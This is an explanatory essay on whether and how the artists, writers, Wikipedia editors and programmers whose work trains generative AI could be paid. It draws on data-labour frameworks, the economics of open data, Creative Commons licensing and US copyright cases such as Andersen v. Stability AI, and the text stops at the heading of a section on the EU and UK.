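# Paying the people whose work trains AI: open sharing and livelihood

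## Who makes AI training data, and on what terms they share it

Companies build generative AI models, which produce text, pictures or computer code, from large collections of other people's work, including news articles, paintings, photographs, encyclopaedia entries, forum answers and software. Most of those people never dealt with the companies and earned nothing from this use of their work. Artists, writers and programmers began to object in large numbers in 2022 and 2023, when image generators and chatbots reached the public, and some sued. Whether a company could pay them, and for what, depends a good deal on how freely they shared the work and whether they make a living from it.

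Kelly McKernan, an illustrator in Nashville who uses the pronoun they, paints in watercolour and acrylic and used to take several commissions a month for book covers and album art. In 2022 they started to notice pictures online that looked like their work but were not. People were typing McKernan's name into image generators. According to a profile in TIME, the chat server of one generator, Midjourney, held evidence of more than 11,000 pictures in McKernan's style, and commissions were drying up. In January 2023 McKernan and two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz, sued Midjourney, the online gallery DeviantArt and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge will hear argument in September 2027 on whether the artists bringing the suit can do so on behalf of artists in general and whether he can decide the claims without a trial, and he has set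 no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

A casual Wikipedia editor might correct a wrong date in the article on their home town, and make perhaps a dozen such corrections in ten years. Each time they save a change, they agree to an open licence, which gives anyone standing permission to reuse the text, including for profit. Developers of language models commonly train on Wikipedia, so this editor's corrections have very likely gone into several models.

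Both contributions reach a model by a similar route. First, somebody copies the work. For pictures, developers have often started from LAION, a non-profit index run by a schoolteacher in Hamburg. The index stores links to publicly accessible images, not the images themselves (Noveck and O'Brien, *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’*, 2023), so developers download the pictures from the sites that host them. The model is then trained on the copies. For an image generator like Stable Diffusion, software adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates that noise using the caption as a hint, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next estimate is slightly closer. A language model is trained similarly on text, by repeatedly predicting the next word of a passage. The finished model is the set of adjusted numbers. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) reports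 that more than 100 terabytes of images went into Stable Diffusion's 4-gigabyte file, which is about 1/25,000 of the size.

A small number of works can still matter a great deal. Baio also interviewed a student who spent less than two dollars adjusting Stable Diffusion to roughly imitate the style of Hollie Mengert, an artist in Los Angeles, using 32 of her illustrations. The student had not heard of her before he started helping another user with the project.

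Some people who make training data are paid. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small tasks for a fee, have labelled images for years, and their labels made possible ImageNet, a large picture collection widely used in computer-vision research. However low the fee, these workers agreed to a task and a price, while McKernan agreed to neither. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Stability AI's head of public policy acknowledged that the company had no arrangement for paying artists, and Ortiz told the senators that nobody had ever asked her, credited her or paid her "one penny".

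*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". An activity counts if it creates or improves data and that data helps someone make money, even if the person doing it is unpaid or unaware of this use. The definition therefore covers labellers, illustrators and Wikipedia editors. An activity can also become data labour long after the fact. Writing a blog in 2010, for example, became data labour if a developer scraped the blog (copied it from the web automatically) in 2020. Messages on a private mailing list would usually fall outside the definition, because nobody makes money from them.

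Some readers find this definition far too broad. Woodgate, in *Dimensions of Data Labor*, describes how the Data Ethics Club, a reading group of researchers and data scientists, discussed the paper. Members thought that leaving a restaurant review or completing a website's are-you-human test was not labour, and that the label slighted both paid data workers and artists whose work companies had taken. They would have preferred "data producers". Their complaint about the word is fair, but the definition doesn't specify who deserves money, and grouping the cases together makes it easier to see where they differ.

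### Openness and livelihood overlap

Li and colleagues describe the differences with six dimensions, each a sliding scale. Two of them, openness and livelihood overlap, bear most directly on payment, and a third, replaceability, affects how much people can ask for. The other three are legibility (whether people know that someone is capturing their activity), end-use awareness (whether they know how the records are used to make money) and collaboration requirement (whether they do the work with others).

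Openness is how freely others can obtain and use the data that results from the work. Li and colleagues place browser logs, search queries and smartphone location traces, which companies guard carefully, at the closed end. They place Wikipedia, the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap and the database Wikidata, whose licences invite reuse, at the open end. Plenty of data falls in between, and data can become more or less open. A government can open up closed records, as Chicago did with ride-hailing trips. People can also withdraw their data. Deleting ratings from a review site takes at least part of their value away from the company, but withdrawing from an open dataset does not recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

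The framework fits ordinary web pages least well. Li and colleagues remark that publishing anything on the web may now be open data labour in practice, because AI companies can scrape it whether or not the author agrees. The scale here conflates permission to use a work with the practical ability to obtain it. Unlike Wikipedia, an illustrator's website offers access without permission, and the lawsuits are largely about whether access is enough.

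Livelihood overlap is the extent to which contributors earn their living from the activity that produces the data. Li and colleagues rate it as low for the clicks that show which search results were useful and for the writing of Wikipedia articles. They rate it as high for the artwork used to train systems like Stable Diffusion and the code used to train GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. This is a generalisation, since much public code began as hobby projects. The companies that use the data need not employ the people who make it. OpenAI scraped articles by journalists who were paid by news organisations, so labour law gives these journalists no control over OpenAI, whatever control it might give employees over their work. Where overlap is high, the model may also threaten the occupation that produced its data, and Li and colleagues would prioritise those cases.

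Finally, replaceability is how easily other data could replace a contributor's. Almost anyone can fix a typo on Wikipedia, but few people can write in a language that existing training data barely covers. Li and colleagues compare those few to translators of rare languages, who can charge more. Replaceability also depends on the model's purpose. Mengert's 32 drawings were a tiny part of the training data for a general image generator, but no other data could replace them for a model meant to draw like Mengert.

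Five cases show how the two main dimensions combine. An activity is "occupational" if it is part of how the person earns a living and "incidental" if it is not.

| Data | Openness | Livelihood overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Closed: the search company keeps them | Incidental |
| Stock photographs sold under contract | Closed: users need a paid licence | Occupational |
| Wikipedia edits | Open: anyone may copy and reuse them | Incidental |
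| Code by a developer paid to work on open-source software | Open: the licence permits reuse | Occupational |
| An illustrator's online portfolio | No open licence, but within reach of scraping | Occupational |

Paid open-source developers can give their work away and still earn a living from it. Employers pay their salaries because they want the software to exist, so the developers don't have to charge users to make rent. Freelance illustrators have no such employer. Their income comes from clients who need to see a portfolio before commissioning anything, and scrapers can usually copy whatever clients can see.

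Stock photographers sell through a company that can pass payments on to them. When the agency Shutterstock announced that it would sell images from OpenAI's generator Dall-E, it also said it would compensate artists, though Li and colleagues found the details unclear. Search users are compensated, in a sense, with a free service. Wikipedia editors get nothing from AI companies, and most expected nothing from anyone.

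A portfolio can also contain work that the illustrator no longer controls. Disney and Penguin Random House had commissioned some of the pictures the student used, and Mengert told Baio that these clients now owned them. She said she would have refused the student permission anyway, but she could not have granted it for those images. The person who made a picture may not hold the right to license it, and money paid to the rights holder may not reach the artist.

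### Telling a living from a pastime

"Occupational" and "incidental" describe a person's situation, which usually can't be determined from the file. A photograph of a harbour at dawn could come from a professional shooting for an agency, a nurse who sells a few prints a month, or a hobbyist who wanted to show it to friends. It has the same value for training in each case.

One person can also go from making art as a pastime to making it for a living. McKernan was still at high school when they joined DeviantArt in 2002, and according to the radio station KCRW they were looking for friends who also made art. Twenty years later, the drawings they posted were part of their trade.

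Paying only people who earn a set share of their income from their work could exclude those whose earnings AI has reduced. Income share is still the obvious test, because tax records show it. In Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives*, McKernan describes a significant drop in income over a year and a return to teaching partly as a result. They attribute some of the drop to AI but can't say how much. If the rule required half of a person's earnings to come from art, McKernan could fail it because their art income had fallen, which is when a claim for lost income is strongest. The rule would also exclude a recent graduate who has yet to sell anything.

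Counting hours would include the graduate again. It would also include the most devoted Wikipedia volunteers, some of whom spend as much time on the encyclopaedia as other people spend at a job, and it could exclude a photographer who sells four well-paid pictures a year. Intent, meaning whether the person made the work in order to sell it, probably comes closest to what people mean by a living, but it is the hardest to verify. It would include somebody who has hoped for years to sell and never has, and exclude the hobbyist who sells a harbour picture ten years after taking it.

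How much the distinction between hobbyists and professionals matters depends on what the money is for. A company that pays for each picture it copies can pay both without checking which is which. A fund meant to replace lost earnings has to tell them apart, and would do better to look at several markers over several years than at one marker on one date.

### Labour or by-product

The argument for paying people who do not earn their living from their data predates the current image generators. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) contrasted two attitudes. Under "data as capital", which the paper described as the prevailing view, data is a by-product of people using free services, and the companies that collect it receive the returns as a reward for enterprise. Under "data as labour", data belongs primarily to the people who generate it, and they receive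 the returns to encourage them to supply more and better data.

Their economic case rests on monopsony, the position of a buyer with so little competition that it can hold down the price it pays. One piece of evidence is an experiment on Mechanical Turk that varied pay at random. It found that an employer who cut pay by a tenth would lose well under a tenth of the work. People responded even less to pay in the group's own ongoing study of a Microsoft scheme that rewarded Bing searches with loyalty points. These results concern small tasks and searches, so they are weak evidence about illustrators, who have other buyers for what they make.

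One objection is that a single person's data is worth almost nothing to a system trained on millions of people's. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that returns to data fall steeply when the aim is to estimate a fixed quantity, but reply that newer systems take on harder tasks as the data grows, so returns may fall only slowly or even rise. This defends the value of data in the aggregate but leaves open how much of it any one person could claim. As remedies, they propose competition between technology companies, regulation, and "data unions" that would bargain for users and could strike by cutting off access to their data. In a shorter piece for a general audience, Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, they also suggest a minimum data wage. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, and the paper notes that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers.

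*Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* treats data as capital, calling it the "essential capital asset of the modern economy", and is concerned with how poorly company accounts record its value. This view fits some cases well, such as web search logs. People don't search in order to produce a log, and the log exists only because the company built the means to record it. The Data Ethics Club similarly suggested treating scattered data, such as social media comments, as a natural resource, and counting the effort of whoever mines it as work. They expected that paying for comments would bring a flood of useless ones.

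Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues concede that a choice between pure labour and pure capital is too simple, since programmers, computing power and the company's own record-keeping all contribute, and that existing labour law fits badly with data people make while consuming something. Data can also be labour at one stage and capital at another. An economic model whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *“Dark labor” claims to upset almost everybody* (2026) treats platform users' behavioural data as unpriced labour that goes into building AI capital.

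The proposal to treat data as labour was developed with platform users in mind, whose data is closed and mostly a by-product of using the platform. Illustration is already widely accepted as work, so illustrators and AI companies dispute only whether the companies owe anything for using it. A union of Wikipedia editors could not strike by withholding text that anyone may already copy. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) objects to treating data as either labour or property, and argues for democratic control over how institutions use data in place of individual rights to payment or exit.

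Li and colleagues fall between these positions. Where data labour overlaps with a livelihood, they want developers to obtain artists' consent, and they want new tools that would let people earn meaningful revenue from companies such as OpenAI. They also suggest that it may be time for claims to "back pay". In other contexts, they say, payment may not always be feasible or desirable. There they propose giving people a voice in how companies design automation, so that it helps them do their work instead of simply replacing them.

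Their stated reason is that nobody can say with confidence what a single data point is worth to a model, which bears on whether payment is feasible. They do not argue directly that payment might be undesirable, although elsewhere in the paper they mention Wikidata contributors who said they would lose motivation if others used their contributions mainly for profit. They also do not say who would grant the voice, or what would happen if a company listened but changed nothing.

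## Why openly shared work is hard to charge for

Even if someone could calculate exactly what a contributor's work is worth to a model, the contributor might not be able to charge that amount. Sellers can insist on payment only when buyers who refuse to pay have to go without, and AI developers can usually get openly shared work without paying.

Economists describe the problem using two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. Rice and an hour of an accountant's time are both rival. Data is non-rival because any number of companies can use it at once, as Jones and Tonetti (2019) explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. Owners can still charge for a non-rival good if it is excludable. For example, a software company can sell the same program to a million customers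 as long as it can keep everyone else from using it.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes data as only partly excludable, because owners can restrict access but copies are easy to make. How excludable it is depends on what the holder has done with it. A search company can sell access to its logs on any terms it likes, whereas Wikipedia's text is free to copy. Even a careful owner has trouble selling data, because buyers want to inspect it before paying, and a buyer who can inspect all of it can copy all of it.

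### The price ceiling

A developer will pay no more for data than the data is worth to it or than it would cost to get the data another way, whichever is less.

Suppose a collection of encyclopaedia articles would add $10 million to the value of a developer's model. If one company owned the articles and controlled access to them, the developer might pay up to $10 million. If anyone could lawfully download a copy, and downloading and cleaning it cost $50,000, the developer would pay at most $50,000, even though the articles would improve the model just as much. If 1,000 people had written equal shares of the collection, the most each could receive would fall from $10,000 to $50, and that $50 would be a fee for saving the developer some downloading and cleaning.

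A free alternative can limit the price even if it contains different data. Suppose there is no free copy of the articles, but a free collection that is nearly as good would add $8 million to the model's value, again at a cost of $50,000. The developer would then pay up to $2.05 million for the articles, which is the extra $2 million of value plus the $50,000 saved by not using the free collection. The limit therefore depends on how replaceable the articles are. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the LAION image index, the web archive Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank among the free collections that hold down prices in private data markets.

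Competition can push the price well below the ceiling. An extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, so rival sellers of the same data can keep undercutting each other. Jones and Tonetti report in *Consumers should own their data* that a model with perfect competition has no equilibrium in which people sell a positive but finite amount of data. They had to assume a single intermediary to get a working market.

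### What an open licence gives away

Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, writes standard licences that authors can attach to their work. Wikipedia uses the Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA) and moved to version 4.0 in 2023. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* lists clearer credit rules among the benefits. Authors cannot withdraw the licence from people who follow its conditions. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's summary, reusers must give credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes. They must release adapted versions under the same licence, which is the share-alike condition. They also may not add legal terms or technical locks that stop others from doing what the licence permits.

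An author who shares work openly has committed to a price of zero. A shop that gives away samples can start charging later, but Wikipedia editors "irrevocably agree to release" their text, according to the edit-box notice quoted in Wikipedia's *Revocation of our licensing is not permitted*. This commitment is a large part of what makes the text useful, because a school can build a course on an article without worrying that its authors will later demand a fee. But it also leaves the authors with nothing to withhold from a very rich user.

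Authors keep their copyright, so they can still sell permission to use the work without credit or share-alike. The sole author of a code library, for example, could charge a company that wants to put it in a closed product. McDowell and Vetter (2024), in *The Realienation of the Commons*, argue that share-alike got in the way of technology companies that wanted to build products on Wikipedia's content. They contrast Wikipedia with Wikidata, whose contributors waive all their rights and so have no conditions they could charge to lift. How much an AI developer would pay to avoid such conditions depends on whether they legally apply to AI training, which lawyers dispute.

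Selling an exemption from share-alike is impractical on Wikipedia because an article has no single seller. Each editor retains the copyright in their own text, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, cannot grant extra permission for it (*A briefing on Wikipedia, copyright and common misconceptions*). A long article may have hundreds of editors, many using pseudonyms, who have rewritten one another's sentences. A developer who wanted to drop share-alike for the whole article would have to find all of them, and any one could refuse. Someone who only corrected a date would probably not need to be asked, since copyright does not protect a bare fact.

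### Work that is open only in practice

Illustrators like Kelly McKernan made no such commitment. Their portfolios are open only because scrapers can reach them, and *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes AI companies relying heavily on scraped work without regard for independent artists' consent. Companies can copy this work for free too, but doing so carries legal risk, which raises the most that artists can charge for it.

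If the developer's lawyers see a one-in-ten chance that a court will order it to pay $3 million, the $50,000 download has an expected cost of $350,000, and the developer should be willing to pay up to that for a licence. If courts decided that this kind of training is covered by fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission, the most it would pay would drop back to $50,000. If they decided firmly against it, the scraped copy would stop being a real alternative, and the most it would pay would rise towards $10 million or the cost of the next-best pictures.

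*The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US judge accepted Anthropic's training on books as fair use but found that its original downloading of them infringed copyright, which led to a $1.5 billion recovery. On their own, an illustrator with 20 pictures online adds very little to a developer's legal risk. That is one reason it matters whether the artists in McKernan's case can sue on behalf of artists in general.

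### Stock and flow

Cooper and colleagues distinguish the stock of existing data from the flow of new data. The stock includes Wikipedia, public code and image archives. The leading developers have already copied much of it, and contributors cannot take those copies back. The flow lasts only as long as people keep making and posting things, and Cooper and colleagues report that it is slowing or moving into private hands. News organisations and image libraries are putting up paywalls, websites are changing their terms to forbid scraping, and large AI companies are signing exclusive deals for new material.

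Contributors' bargaining power therefore comes mostly from new work, but new work is worth more in some fields than in others. An encyclopaedia that nobody updated would soon lack the latest election results, whereas a drawing style goes out of date much more slowly. An illustrator whose style a model can already imitate gains little protection by hiding new pictures, and loses the clients who would have seen them.

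Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a case in which being able to withhold data helps a creator even though nobody is paid for it. An online marketplace sells pictures by two creators and pictures from an AI system trained on their work. A creator who leaves takes her data with her, and the AI gets worse. The marketplace therefore keeps the price of the creators' pictures low enough that the weaker creator still makes sales and stays. The result depends heavily on there being only two creators, because losing either one is a serious loss to the marketplace. One departure would hardly affect a marketplace with a million photographers, and a company that had already scraped the pictures would lose only future ones.

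Withholding work also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Website owners mostly object through restrictive terms of service or a robots.txt file, which asks automated crawlers to stay away. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) argues that these tools often can't distinguish one purpose from another, so their spread may gradually close the open web and harm non-commercial data collection.

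### Data strikes

Contributors who have little power individually can act together. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies depend on data that people make. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), deliberately supplying misleading data (data poisoning), or giving data to a competitor. Fan-fiction writers have tried both strikes and poisoning, by taking down public stories and by deliberately writing sexually explicit ones.

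A strike that only withholds new data needs no legal support, but one that deletes old data needs a right to deletion and a rule that companies retrain or discard models trained on that data. Otherwise, companies keep what the models learned. Such a rule has some precedent, since in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

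The main obstacle is diminishing returns. Once a developer has a great deal of data, losing a little of it barely affects the model. Jones and Tonetti fitted curves to published image-recognition results, some from training sets of 300 million images, and estimated that, on average, the error rate is proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.082. On that curve, a strike that removed 1 per cent of the images would raise the error rate by less than 0.1 per cent, and one that removed 10 per cent would raise it by about 0.9 per cent. Removing half would raise it by about 6 per cent, so a model that got 20 pictures in 100 wrong would get about 21 wrong.

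This calculation assumes that the strikers' images are typical. Vincent and colleagues point out that a strike can do much more damage if it targets one kind of data or recruits especially valuable contributors. A few hundred people who write in a language that training data barely covers might achieve more than a million people who post holiday photographs. Contributors who are easy to replace must strike in very large numbers, which is hard to organise. Vincent's dissertation (2022) concludes that leverage requires coordination because data is worth much more in aggregate. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the task to the decades of collective action behind labour rights, and notes that companies have begun revising their terms of service to force consent.

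Small groups may do better by helping a competitor, because diminishing returns then work in their favour. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80 per cent of its best possible performance. That might not change the original company's behaviour, since the rival also needs money and customers.

Wikipedia editors are badly placed to strike because they can withhold only updates, and readers would be the first to miss them. Vincent and colleagues expect most strikes on shared resources like Wikipedia to do substantially more harm than good, because they also hurt organisations the strikers have no complaint against.

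### What contributors and platforms can still sell

A free copy limits what anyone can charge for the content, but developers may still pay for things the free copy lacks. For example, a company whose chatbot answers questions about current events needs an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. If updating and maintaining its own copy would cost $400,000 a year in engineers' time, the company would pay up to that much for a service that delivers changes quickly and reliably and has support staff to call when it fails. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for heavy users, sells roughly this.

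Legal certainty is also worth money. An audit that Cooper and colleagues cite found missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information for about 65 per cent of the datasets in AI repositories. In the LAION-5B image index, fewer than one entry in 1,000 has any licence data. A photo agency that can show it has permission for every picture can therefore charge for that assurance, even if many of the same pictures are easy to find online.

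Work that nobody has done yet has no free copy to compete with. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe companies such as Mercor, which connects AI laboratories with experts who produce training material to order and had annual revenue of about $450 million. A funder could commission a set of encyclopaedia articles in the same way and then publish them under an open licence. The funder would pay the writers for their time, so it would no longer matter to them that free copies limit the price of the finished text.

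Except for commissions, these sales mostly pay whoever runs the service or controls access, and that is often not the contributor. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that 17 paid only intermediaries, such as Reddit, and not the people who made the data.

### Did people who chose an open licence waive payment?

The argument that contributors consented to AI training is straightforward, because they gave permission for any purpose and nobody hid the commercial part from them. Wikimedia's terms of use state that the licences "do allow commercial uses of your contributions", and its *License information* page for people downloading its data makes the same point. Contributors benefited from the arrangement, since they could build on each other's text without asking. A permission for any purpose is also meant to cover purposes that nobody has thought of yet. When Creative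 Commons reviewed its advice on open licensing for *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), it concluded that the advice still held up.

One reply is that contributors shared their work on certain conditions. Someone who wrote for Wikipedia in 2008 could expect anyone who adapted the text to credit it and share the result on the same terms. McDowell and Vetter see this exchange as the point of the licence, because it leads shared work to produce more shared work. A closed chatbot that repeats the substance of an article without naming it gives no credit and shares nothing in return. Creative Commons itself acknowledges that AI systems have limited ways to credit sources and few ways for contributors to consent.

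Another reply is that contributors could not have foreseen this use. The Creative Commons review concedes that the original advice "was developed for a world of reuse by people". *Wikimedia Terms of Use* (2023), a blogger's commentary on the terms, calls it "completely understandable" that contributors to a charity's free website would expect mainly non-commercial use. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, is certain that vast numbers of contributors to resources like Wikipedia will think the outcome unjust even if courts find the training lawful.

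The reply about conditions seems stronger than the one about foresight. Anyone who started editing in 2025 can't say they didn't foresee AI training, because it was common knowledge by then that AI companies trained on Wikipedia. The foresight reply also fits poorly with a licence that allows use for "any purpose". The licence's conditions, by contrast, were there from the start. But if a company ignores them, the contributor has a claim to credit or to share-alike, and money isn't obviously the right substitute. Neither reply changes the price ceiling, because the free copy remains available.

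The waiver argument is also more limited than it may seem, because editors who promised not to charge for copies did not promise to oppose every other way of funding the work. They can consistently offer their text for free and ask the companies that profit from it to contribute to its upkeep. Creative Commons is moving in this direction with *CC Signals*, a framework for stating how AI systems may use shared work and what those who use it should give back. The argument doesn't apply to McKernan, who chose no open licence.

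### The economists' case against charging

Once data exists, letting another user have it costs nothing, so any price that turns a user away wastes the benefit that user would have had. Suppose a university laboratory would get $30,000 of benefit from the encyclopaedia collection, but the collection's owner charges $50,000. The laboratory goes without, and nobody else is better off.

Jones and Tonetti (2020) conclude that society may gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. In a worked example from the 2019 version of their paper, companies that own the data they collect share only 13 per cent of it with other firms, for fear of helping competitors, and welfare is about 93 per cent of the best possible level. If consumers own the data instead, they sell 49 per cent of it to other firms, and welfare is above 99 per cent of that level. A complete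 government ban on data sales reduces welfare to about 40 per cent. Jones and Tonetti present these figures as illustrations, not as estimates for a real economy.

They conclude that people should own their data and sell it widely, not that data should be free, so they are awkward allies for anyone who opposes payment. They also treat data as a by-product of buying things, such as the record a car makes as someone drives it, so nobody has to be paid to create it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Those definitions matter here because an illustration is not a by-product. Cooper and colleagues set out the usual economic reason for copyright, which is that people will not invest in creative work if others can copy it freely.

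A price on data could also shut out small developers. A $5 million licence would be a minor expense for Google but could exceed the whole budget of a university project. Legal uncertainty already favours companies with large legal teams, and Cooper and colleagues warn that exclusive deals concentrate access further. Free data only partly solves this, because training a large model also takes computing power that few organisations can afford, as Vincent and colleagues observe. Still, a small developer that has the computing power should not also have to pay for openly shared work such as an encyclopaedia.

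These objections apply only to charging for copying, and contributors can receive money in other ways. Suppose a government charged AI companies a levy of 2 per cent of their revenue from AI products. A company with $1 billion in such revenue would pay $20 million whether or not it had trained on Wikipedia, so it would have no reason to leave Wikipedia out. A university laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing and could use the same text. But a levy doesn't measure whose work was useful, so somebody has to decide who receives the money. Grants and commissions avoid part of that difficulty by paying for new work directly, and the finished work stays free to use.

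This reasoning fits Wikipedia better than illustration. Wikipedia's editors have written for 25 years without charging, so a price would restrict use of the encyclopaedia without being needed to get it written. An illustrator who cannot charge may stop illustrating, or stop posting, as some photographers on the free picture site Unsplash did after it released their work for AI training. A price on illustrations would therefore turn away some users, but it would also get pictures made that otherwise wouldn't be. A levy would have to replace a good part of an illustrator's income to get those pictures made.

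## Consent: what contributors can permit, refuse or attach conditions to

A company can ask contributors for permission, pay them, or do both. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its authors whether an AI company could train on their books for $2,500 a title, and they could refuse. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, doesn't pay the volunteers on its Common Voice project, who record themselves reading sentences aloud so that anyone can use the recordings to build speech-recognition software.

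Adobe trained its image generator Firefly, released in 2023, largely on pictures that photographers and illustrators had uploaded to its stock library. It did not ask their permission first, relying on the general terms they had already accepted. It later paid them a bonus but gave them no way to keep their pictures out. Stability AI neither asked nor paid the artists who are suing it.

Wikipedia editors are harder to place, since they agreed to every use in advance and nobody asked them about AI in particular.

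For some people, no payment makes up for not being asked. Hollie Mengert said she would have refused the student who imitated her drawings, and paying her afterwards would have left the imitation in circulation. Other illustrators would gladly license their work at a decent price, and for them the right to refuse is useful mainly because it makes the developer negotiate.

### United States

Copyright owners can refuse, or attach licence conditions to, only uses that legally require their permission. Under the Creative Commons licences, for example, the conditions do not apply where an exception to copyright, such as fair use, already allows the copying. So if US courts hold that AI training is fair use, illustrators can't forbid it, and Wikipedia's editors can't require credit or share-alike for it.

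Judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four things: the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative" (does something different from the original); the nature of the work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training in the same week of June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. The authors complained that the models would produce competing books, and he answered that teaching schoolchildren to write does that too. He treated the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded as a separate matter and left it to a jury, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* describes. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed therefore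 compensates authors for the downloading, but gives them no right to refuse training on books that a company buys.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. He thought a model could flood the market with works that compete with its training data, and that this would often make unlicensed training unlawful. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of such competition, and his ruling covered only the 13 who sued. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) also stresses that both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the authors were still pursuing Meta in February 2026 over its use of file-sharing networks to get the books.

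Chhabria's reasoning is more promising for illustrators than Alsup's. Image generators compete directly for the commissions that illustrators live on, and an illustrator who could prove lost commissions would have the evidence that Chhabria found missing. But such losses are hard to prove, and Kelly McKernan can't say how much of their lost income is due to AI.

The first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use went against the developer on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had built an AI search tool with material derived from the summaries of legal points in Westlaw, a rival service. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with a lower court that this infringed copyright, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants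 Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the rights holders' reading, that the ruling bodes badly for generative AI developers facing similar claims. But the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The case against Ross also looks easier than most, because Ross copied from a direct competitor.

The next big ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing more than a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 both sides asked him to decide the case without a trial. The US Justice Department urged him to find that training is fair use, though he doesn't have to follow its view. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the department wants courts to judge a company's internal training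 separately from what its model shows the public.

In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones (Albanese, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict over funding, which the author denies. The writers therefore lost some of the kind of market evidence that was decisive in *Kadrey*. By late November the two sides had finished filing their arguments, and Stein had yet to schedule a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

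Two other California cases are undecided. A judge heard argument on 21 October about Anthropic's training on song lyrics but did not rule that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). In April another judge let the photo agency Getty Images go ahead with most of its claim that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs (Bloomberg Law, *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal*, 2026).

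The artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is moving more slowly. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to continue, including the theory that distributing the model amounts to distributing their pictures. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, notes that he made this theory depend on whether the model contains the pictures in some form. Stable Diffusion's file is far too small to hold all its training images, so the artists need experts to show what it does hold. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. Orrick has postponed the case twice this year and, according to PayAuthors, said he doesn't expect to do so again.

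McKernan may no longer be a named plaintiff. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, lists eight artists as plaintiffs, including Andersen and Ortiz but not McKernan. If Orrick lets the eight represent artists in general, a win could still cover McKernan.

### Suing over credit alone

Some contributors would settle for credit, and US law appears to offer them a way to insist on it. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects the credit and licence information attached to a work. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy this information too.

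Programmers who had posted code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, sued under section 1202, saying that AI models were producing code very similar to theirs with the credit and licence removed. They did not claim that the new code infringed their copyright. Many courts apply section 1202 only when someone removes the information from an identical copy, and a model's output usually differs at least slightly from the original. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) opposed the programmers, arguing that a win would create a freestanding right to credit, which Congress never passed.

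On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the programmers' claims, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). A month earlier a judge had dismissed a 3D artist's similar suit against Meta, though Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist may try again. For now, open-source developers who want only credit for their code are in a weaker position than novelists whose books a company pirated.

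### European Union and United Kingdom

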